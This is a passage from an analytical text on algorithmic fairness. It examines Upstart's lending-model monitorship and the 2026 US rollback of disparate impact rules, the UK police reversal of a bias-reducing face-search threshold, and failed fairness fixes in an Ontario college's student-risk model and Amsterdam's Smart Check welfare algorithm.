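Upstart and the monitor also disagreed about when Upstart should use adversarial debiasing, a newer search method it had developed in which a second model detects disparities and the first learns to reduce them. Upstart accepted that it must search for an alternative model when the ratio fell below 0.90. But, citing operating costs, it planned to use the new method to reduce approval disparities only when the ratio fell below 0.80. Between 0.80 and 0.90, it would normally use a more traditional search. The monitor thought that if the new method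 worked well, Upstart should use it whenever the ratio was below 0.90.

This dispute is narrower than the one over accuracy, because Upstart agreed to search for alternatives in either case, but it could still affect many applicants. If the newer method finds better alternatives, a group with a ratio of 0.81 would miss improvements available to a group at 0.79.

Upstart also proposed a special purpose credit program, through which US law lets lenders offer better terms to disadvantaged groups. The program would have lowered interest rates for borrowers targeted by neighbourhood, and each bank could have decided whether to take part. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to collaborate on the program or endorse it, but gave no view on its merits.

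### Later work on less discriminatory algorithms

Legal scholars and computer scientists have since taken up the question the monitorship left unresolved. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black, John Logan Koepke and colleagues argue that developers can usually build many models with similar accuracy but different disparities. They conclude that the law should require companies in areas such as lending to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models before using one.

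Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun (2024) developed a method to search this way among simple linear models. Given limits on performance, it either finds a less discriminatory model or proves that none exists within those limits. That could settle arguments about whether a lender has looked hard enough. But someone still has to choose the limits, and Upstart and the monitor disagreed about that choice.

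Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas, in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that a purely numerical definition can't work, partly because results on past data don't show how models will compare on new data. They think the law has to rely on a standard of reasonableness. This is more consistent with the monitor's reading of the law than with a demand for exact equality, but it doesn't specifically support the 68% interval.

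### The law after 2026

The monitor and the parties had asked regulators to explain what they expected of lenders, and for a time regulators seemed likely to do so. In June 2024, consumer groups urged the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, to require searches for less discriminatory models. The bureau issued a report the same day saying it already required them, according to American Banker.

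Federal policy has since reversed. An executive order in April 2025 told agencies to move away from disparate impact, and the CFPB proposed new lending rules that November. The final version, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July 2026. The bureau now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending, does not cover disparate impact. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the bureau reasons that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and that those words do not refer to a policy's effects.

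The CFPB had never taken this position before, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed it (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact before the rule took effect (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed the doctrine from its guidance and deferred upcoming fair lending examinations (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

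The new rule also restricts the kind of program that Upstart had proposed. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026), a critical summary by consumer lawyers, concludes that the rule leaves for-profit lenders almost unable to offer special purpose credit programs. In June the CFPB had already withdrawn its guidance on running them, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026).

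None of this definitively ends disparate impact claims in lending. Courts had accepted such claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and it is unclear whether they will agree with the bureau's new reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Home loans also come under the Fair Housing Act, and the CFPB's rule can't change the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling that this law covers disparate impact.

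On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the CFPB's changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. As of early December, neither suit appears to have produced a ruling on whether the rule is lawful.

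Some states have moved in the opposite direction. New Jersey's disparate impact rule took effect in late 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The lenders argue that the rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Also in September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending. Smith (2026) welcomed the guidance in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

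The New Jersey suit could affect the kind of search the monitor recommended. The models in that search didn't use race as an input, but the monitor used estimates of race to choose among them. If a court treated that choice as disparate treatment, a lender could face legal risk for adopting a fairer model, even if it was just as accurate. If courts reject the argument, lenders in New Jersey will still have to decide how much accuracy a fairer model may lose, even though federal regulators no longer ask them to look for one.

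## The British police decision to undo a bias fix in face searches

Upstart rejected a fairer model before using it, whereas British police chiefs adopted a fairer setting for the software that searches custody photographs. They dropped it the next month because searches were producing far fewer possible suspects. The published figures measure the drop in leads but not how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person, so they don't show how the fix affected accuracy.

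### How a face search works

The Police National Database combines records from forces across the UK, including about 19 million custody images, the photographs police take of people they detain. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, can search these images for the suspect's face. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month with an algorithm from the company Cognitec, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

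The algorithm scores each custody image for its similarity to the suspect's picture. The system returns the highest-scoring images above a cut-off called the match threshold. A trained operator then compares the faces by eye and passes any likely match to the investigating officer.

If the suspect's own photo scores below the threshold, the police miss a true match. If the suspect isn't in the database but someone else's photo scores above the threshold, the search returns a false match. A false match puts the lookalike at risk, and the lookalike usually belongs to the same demographic group as the suspect.

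Raising the threshold can only remove matches, so it can't increase the false match rate for any group. The gap between two groups' rates can't exceed the higher rate, so it approaches zero as both rates do. But the higher threshold also removes some true matches.

### What the laboratory measured

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, to test the algorithm. For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody images. The custody images were split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. The volunteer's photo was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for 3,914.

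| Match threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True matches found, everyone | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
| False match rate, everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
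| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 cuts the gap between the rates for Black and white women from 57 percentage points to about ten. But the ratio between the rates rises from about five to about 100, so anyone measuring bias by the ratio would conclude that the higher threshold made the bias worse. The gap is the better measure here, because a Black woman in the database is much less likely to be wrongly picked out at 0.80 than at 0.70.

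At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false matches, but the algorithm found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers. A very high threshold therefore meets the equalized odds requirement of equal false positive rates but not the requirement of equal true positive rates.

The results for individual groups are imprecise. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and their false match rate at 0.80 could plausibly be from 5% to 15%. At 0.85 the laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups, which is its criterion for calling a system equitable. With 60 people, a test can easily miss a real gap. This standard is much weaker than a Seldonian safety test, which returns a model only when the data show that the gap is small.

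The rates also don't apply directly to police work. The volunteers' photos were mostly sharp and well framed, but CCTV stills often aren't. The real database is about 100 times larger than the test one, which gives each search many more chances to find a lookalike.

Most police searches are also for white men. The laboratory reweighted its results to match arrest figures in which white men made up 69% of arrests and Black women about 1%. At a threshold of 0.70, white men would then make up 29% of the top-ranked false matches and Black women 9%. White men would still be the largest group, but their share of false matches would be far below their share of arrests.

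### The order and the reversal

The Home Office had the laboratory's draft findings by March 2024, according to the policing minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026, *Police*). Police chiefs learned of the bias that September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the order the following month after forces complained. Ministers first heard about the bias in October 2024, according to another answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*.

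The public heard nothing until 4 December 2025, when the Home Office published the test results. A week later, Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* revealed the reversal, citing internal documents from the chiefs' council. The documents acknowledge that the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias" by race, age and sex. They also show that the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and that forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit".

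In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said the data protection regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

The Home Office and the chiefs' council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use, but the Home Office says that the algorithm finds over 99% of true matches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, a rate that high corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

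### Leads are not accuracy

The fall from 56% to 14% means that 42 of every 100 searches stopped returning anyone, which would be about 10,500 a month at 25,000 searches a month. Each lost result could have either helped police identify a suspect or listed only the wrong people, and the percentages don't distinguish between the two.

If the laboratory's rates applied and half of all suspects had a photo in the database, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 would cut the share of searches that return a possible match from 66% to 49%. But the share of correct searches, meaning those that find the suspect or return nobody when the suspect isn't in the database, would rise from 84% to 99%. Police who counted only possible matches would think the tool had got worse. Accuracy would start to fall only above 0.85, dropping to 96% at 0.90.

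If police photos were as clear as the laboratory's, nearly all the lost matches must have been false. In the laboratory, the algorithm found 92% of the people who were in the database even at a threshold of 0.90. So if 14 police searches in 100 still returned a match at that threshold, only about 15 suspects in 100 could have been in the database. The higher threshold would then have removed about 41 false matches and one true one. But blurred or badly angled photos lower the scores of true matches too, and if the police had enough photos like that, many of the 42 lost matches could have been correct.

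The police could have settled the question with fairly little work by taking old searches from solved cases, where they knew who the suspect was, and counting how many true matches scored between the two thresholds. If they did, they have not published the result. Without that count, the chiefs could not know whether giving up fairness would help solve more crimes or only produce longer lists of possible matches.

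### The defence, and how well it holds up

The best argument for the lower threshold is that an operator can reject a false match but can't recover a true one that the system never showed. A missed match may leave a violent offender free, while a rejected false match does little harm. The Home Office says that search results are intelligence, not evidence, and that officers always look for corroboration before acting. After the test, the police reissued their training and guidance. According to the documents seen by Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025.

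Human review reduces the number of mistakes, but it doesn't spread them more evenly across groups. Suppose operators and investigators wrongly accept one in 100 false matches in every group. At a threshold of 0.80, 100,000 searches for Black women who aren't in the database would produce 9,900 false matches, and reviewers would accept 99 of them. The same number of such searches for white women would produce 100 false matches, and reviewers would accept one. To equalize these errors, reviewers would have to accept false matches of Black women about one-hundredth as often as those of white women.

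Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raised the question of whether the technology is useful only if users accept its biases. He called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". The APCC, the association of the police and crime commissioners who oversee forces, said the absence of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design".

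Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* has since described how police wrongly arrested Alvi Choudhury over a crime committed 100 miles away. He offered proof that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day, but officers took him into custody anyway. His photo was in the system only because of an earlier wrongful arrest, in 2021. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, dates what appears to be the same case to January 2026. The case shows that the human checks can fail, though a higher threshold might not have prevented the arrest, since that depends on how similar the algorithm judged the two faces to be.

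Instead of choosing between the two thresholds, the police could have set a separate threshold for each group or adopted newer software. Separate thresholds would raise the same legal problem as race-specific cut-offs in bail decisions, but newer software would not. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the false match rate of Cognitec's algorithm for the worst-affected group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% in a 2018 update to 0.5% in a version submitted for testing in 2024.

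The Home Office chose to replace the algorithm with one from another company, Idemia. When the laboratory tested the new algorithm on the same images, it found every true match with no false matches for any group across a range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. Fairness required no loss of accuracy on those images, so part of the loss the police had attributed to fairness came from the old software. CCTV stills will be harder to match, and a result based on 60 Black women can't rule out a small gap. Still, the new algorithm is a far better starting point than the old one at either threshold.

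### What happened in 2026

The replacement algorithm, which was supposed to remove the bias, has been delayed. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to test it in operational use early in 2026 and have it running that year. By November 2026, more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias, forces were still waiting for it, and the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) said only that they could start rolling it out "from next year".

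UK police ran 291,341 face searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary of official inspection findings by the face-comparison company CaraComp. That share is well above even the original 56%. If the police calculated both figures the same way, the increase suggests that they have not gone back to the stricter threshold.

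The inspection tested the human-review defence. Ministers asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. HMICFRS had urged forces in 2025 to "fully exploit" these searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Its report, published on 11 November 2026, found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The other findings here come from press coverage relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some investigators did not know that a match wasn't evidence, and some acted without enough corroboration. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action.

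These findings badly weaken the argument that checks by trained staff make the bias harmless, although they don't show how often those checks fail. Police forces also don't always log their searches, according to CaraComp, so some mistakes may be impossible to trace.

A week before the inspection report, the government announced that it would legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) sets out plans for an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Police technology would have to pass rigorous independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and a legal code of practice would govern its use.

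A duty to test alone would not have prevented the reversal in 2024, because the police already had an independent test showing the bias when they lowered the threshold again. A limit on the gap might have prevented it, if the limit applied to the threshold in daily use and not just to the algorithm's best setting. The new body could seek an injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology, but the government's announcement doesn't specify a maximum gap.

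## Partial fixes that failed in student support and welfare checks

British police chiefs abandoned a fix that had made face searches fairer, but an organisation can also keep a fix that does nothing or hurts the people it was meant to help. Researchers found both kinds of failed fix when they tested fairness methods on a Canadian college's student records. Amsterdam found in a live trial that its corrected welfare algorithm was still biased. These are the strongest cases against improving fairness without a guarantee, although a guarantee would have prevented only some of the failures.

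### A college that could only adjust the scores

Many colleges buy early-warning systems that predict which students will struggle, so that advisers can contact them. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six fairness methods on records from a public college in Ontario. The college had bought a platform that selects and builds models automatically. Staff could see little of how the platform prepared the data and couldn't change the algorithm it chose. Vendors' contracts generally forbid customers to modify a model, so a college that finds a gap between groups has to adjust the model's scores instead of retraining it.

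The researchers couldn't test the vendor's live model either. Instead, they trained a replica of the same general type on the college's data and treated it as a black box. They can't tell how closely the replica's predictions match the real system's, so its error rates are only a rough guide to the size of the problem.

The replica predicts at enrolment whether students will complete their programme in the time allowed. A false positive is a struggling student who the model predicts will succeed, and who so never appears on an adviser's list. A false negative is a student who would have succeeded anyway but takes up an adviser's time. Before any fix, the replica missed 56% of struggling women and 41% of struggling men. It predicted success for 92% of international students and 76% of domestic students.

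### What the six methods changed

McConvey and colleagues applied each method separately to age, gender and residency, and counted how many of 42,138 test predictions changed.

| Method | How it works | Age | Gender | Residency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GetFair | Moves a single cut-off that applies to everyone | 1,189 | 942 | 942 |
| Decoupled classifiers | Recalibrates the scores separately for each group | 23 | 0 | 0 |
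| Reject option | Decides borderline cases in favour of a disadvantaged group and against the others | 1,693 | 1,688 | 1,141 |
| Modification with bias scores (MBS) | Reverses predictions that score above a limit on an estimate of bias | 0 | 4,842 | 76 |
| Bias mitigation post-processing | Uses a second model to estimate how a prediction would change if the student belonged to another group | 86 | 0 | 706 |
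| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Sets a cut-off for each group so that the same share is predicted to succeed | 14,326 | 14,329 | 15,485 |

McConvey and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. Some methods change almost nothing and leave the existing inequality in place. Three of the six changed no predictions for at least one attribute. Other methods bring groups' fairness figures closer together by reclassifying many students, which moves the errors around without helping anyone much. The researchers call this "fairness theatre" because it improves the figures on the college's dashboard without improving the students' situation.

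The clearest example is MBS, which looked for the most accurate set of changes that would keep the true positive rates for women and men within five points of each other. The gap fell from 3.5 points to 0.3, but the false positive rate rose from 0.561 to 0.837 for women and from 0.406 to 0.734 for men. The published rates imply that about 3,400 of the 4,842 students whom MBS took off the at-risk list were struggling. The number of struggling students on the list would have fallen from about 5,900 to 2,500.

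The gap between women and men was already within the five-point limit, so a third category probably triggered these changes. That category consists of the 42 students in the test data whose gender was missing or recorded as something other than male or female. Only 18 of them succeeded, and the replica had wrongly flagged six of those 18. MBS apparently brought this small group within the limit by changing the predictions of more than a tenth of all students.

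Group-balanced conformal prediction changed about a third of all predictions. It predicted success for only 44% to 50% of each group, so about half of all students would have been on the list. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. McConvey and colleagues say that this equalises harm rather than benefit. That seems too harsh, because the method would have caught 88% of struggling women, up from 44%, if the college had enough advisers.

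The large number of flags also came from the target the researchers chose. The replica predicted success for about 82% of students overall, so setting a target of 82% for every group should have equalised the rates with roughly the same caseload. The researchers report no such test. In the four public programmes described earlier, separate cut-offs worked well when the number of places stayed fixed.

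The reject option and bias mitigation both require a designated disadvantaged group, and the researchers programmed both to pick the smallest group. For residency, this was international students, whom the replica already predicted to succeed more often than other students. The reject option widened the residency gap from 16 points to 21, and bias mitigation widened it to 20. With bias mitigation, the share of struggling international students who were missed also rose from 56% to 77%.

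When the researchers instead chose the group with the lowest rate of predicted success, the reject option cut the gap to about nine points but missed more struggling domestic students than before. Bias mitigation changed nothing. Comparing the groups' rates before choosing would have prevented the original mistake, so this result is stronger evidence against careless fixes than against partial ones.

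### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had far more control than the college. It built its own model to screen welfare applications, chose its own fairness definition and could retrain the model at any time. *The Limits of Ethical AI* introduces an investigation of the system by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city disclosed the model and ran the journalists' tests on confidential data.

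The model, Smart Check, scored each application on 15 facts, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. It was an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how each fact affects the score. It did not use gender, nationality or age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation, which can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases.

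The city defined fairness as an equal "false positive share", meaning that the model wrongly flags the same proportion of all applicants in each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares this with other definitions, using figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| All flags, as a share of applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
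| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants who didn't warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model appears biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The city's definition also understates the risk to non-Dutch applicants who have done nothing wrong. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had about a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position. This is because a smaller proportion of the non-Dutch applicants in these data had nothing to investigate.

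Before deploying the model, the city tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022, and staff re-examined the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

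The city then reweighted the training data, which came from about 3,400 past investigations. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had warranted investigation and to non-Western applicants who hadn't, and less weight to the other two combinations. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and suspicion in the training data. After retraining, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal.

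The city did not try to correct the other gaps, and some grew. Full-time parents who didn't warrant investigation were already more likely to be flagged than similar people without children, and reweighting widened that difference. Still, the new model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. According to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the city's Algorithm Register, the model also treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

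### What the live pilot showed

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check in 2023. Accounts differ on the exact months and on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. The biases had mostly reversed:

- Nationality: the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.
- Sex: it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.
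- Parenthood: it was more likely to wrongly flag people with children, which the city had not checked.

The model also flagged more people than the old process, and they were barely more likely to warrant investigation. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a cut-off that was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have fixed the excess flagging by raising the cut-off, but nobody has firmly explained why the bias changed direction.

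Some of the reversal may have been chance. The published accounts don't give margins of error for the pilot, but suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%, a difference of 3.3 percentage points with a margin of error of about 3.6. If the pilot was too small to establish bias, it also couldn't show that the city's fix had made the model fair.

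### The city's view and the claimants' view

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not say definitely that it was not discriminating. He and some colleagues would have preferred to test it for about another year. By the time the pilot stopped, the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

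The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had opposed the project long before the pilot. It persuaded the city to use fewer variables and leave out age, but then stopped cooperating. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It called the algorithm "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) mentions the council's "valuable input" but omits its main advice.

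Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, told the journalists that it had distrusted the system from the start. She also considered the caseworkers' process discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, the burden of documenting every change in a claimant's life, and officials' distrust of claimants. A screening tool that was more accurate or treated groups more evenly would not have addressed these objections.

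Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to caseworkers was also a decision. Caseworkers' errors affected women and Dutch nationals more, the same groups that the model wrongly flagged more often in the pilot. Stopping the pilot was reasonable, because the model led to more investigations without being noticeably better at choosing them. But the city returned to a biased process that it had never systematically tried to correct.

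### Who gains and who loses from mitigation

Two failures are too few to show how often fairness methods go wrong, but Chen, Li and colleagues provide broader evidence in *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025). They tested eight methods on five datasets about income, reoffending, credit, bank marketing and healthcare. They combined the datasets' sensitive attributes with four types of model to make 44 tasks, and ran each method 20 times on each.

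In 32 of the tasks, they compared two groups, an advantaged one and a disadvantaged one. With eight methods, this gave 256 comparisons for each group. The table counts statistically significant changes:

| Measure | Group | Rose | No clear change | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable decisions | Disadvantaged | 164 | 84 | 8 |
| Favourable decisions | Advantaged | 19 | 104 | 133 |
| True positive rate | Disadvantaged | 142 | 103 | 11 |
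| True positive rate | Advantaged | 19 | 107 | 130 |

Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum pattern because one group tends to gain when the other loses. Earlier studies of image and language models had found levelling down, which also appeared in tests of Meta's housing ads. These results are fairly reassuring for an operator considering a partial fix, because the disadvantaged group received fewer favourable decisions in only 3% of comparisons. However, the method made no clear difference in a third of them.

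In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a reweighting method like Amsterdam's did especially well. It raised the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions in 21 of 32 tasks and lowered it in none. On average, that group gained 3.6 points and the advantaged group lost 4.3. However, Chen and colleagues split each dataset at random, so the test cases resembled the training cases. This kind of experiment can't reproduce what happened in Amsterdam, where the fix also worked on earlier applications and failed only when the city used it on new ones.

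The study also counts any increase in favourable decisions as a benefit, even when the decisions are mistaken. The disadvantaged group's false positive rate rose in 156 of the 256 comparisons (61%). A loan applicant may welcome a mistaken approval, at least at first, but when the "favourable" outcome is a prediction that a student needs no help, more false positives mean that more struggling students are missed. The apparent gains therefore can't be carried over to support programmes without checking how each type of error affects people.

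Chen and colleagues also applied the method they considered best to disadvantaged people alone, to avoid taking anything from the advantaged group. In the two-group tasks, accuracy was usually about the same as when they applied it to everyone, but the gap in favourable decisions was larger in half of the tasks. The overall rate of favourable decisions rose by 3.3 points, compared with 2.3 when they applied the method to everyone. This partial improvement has no obvious loser, but it requires extra places, which a college with a fixed number of advisers doesn't have.

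### What a guarantee would have caught

A formal guarantee could have failed in some of the same ways, because a definition that only compares groups can't detect that both are worse off. MBS enforced a five-point limit on equal opportunity and met it on the test data, yet it still took thousands of struggling students off the list. The result would have passed a Seldonian safety test comparing women and men with 95% confidence. Equalized odds might not have caught the problem either, because the gap in false positive rates also shrank, from 15.5 points to 10.3.

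Limiting each group's error rate separately would have worked better. The college could have required 95% confidence that a new version did not miss a larger share of struggling women or of struggling men than the old one did. MBS would have failed this requirement by a wide margin. Seldonian algorithms can enforce such conditions, as they did in the diabetes simulation.

An ordinary fairness guarantee would have rejected the fixes that did nothing and the ones that helped the wrong group. With more than 17,000 students in each residency group, sampling error adds only about two points to the observed gap. A test with a ten-point limit would have rejected the decoupled classifiers, which left a 16-point gap, and the two methods that widened the gap. But a five-point limit on true positive rates that included students of unknown gender would have rejected every version, because only 18 of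 those students were successful, too few to confirm a gap that small.

Amsterdam might not have had enough data to pass such a test. With a five-point limit on the gap in false positive shares, a test based on Hoeffding's inequality would need about 3,500 applicants in each group, even if the observed gap were zero. A less cautious test would need fewer. If the model had passed, the guarantee would not have covered parents, whom the city hadn't thought to check, and it might not have held for new applicants who differed from the earlier ones.

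Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination once it has occurred. In Amsterdam, monitoring during the pilot revealed the reversal. A failed safety test could have kept Smart Check from being used on real applicants, but caseworkers would then have continued screening them with the biases the city had already measured.
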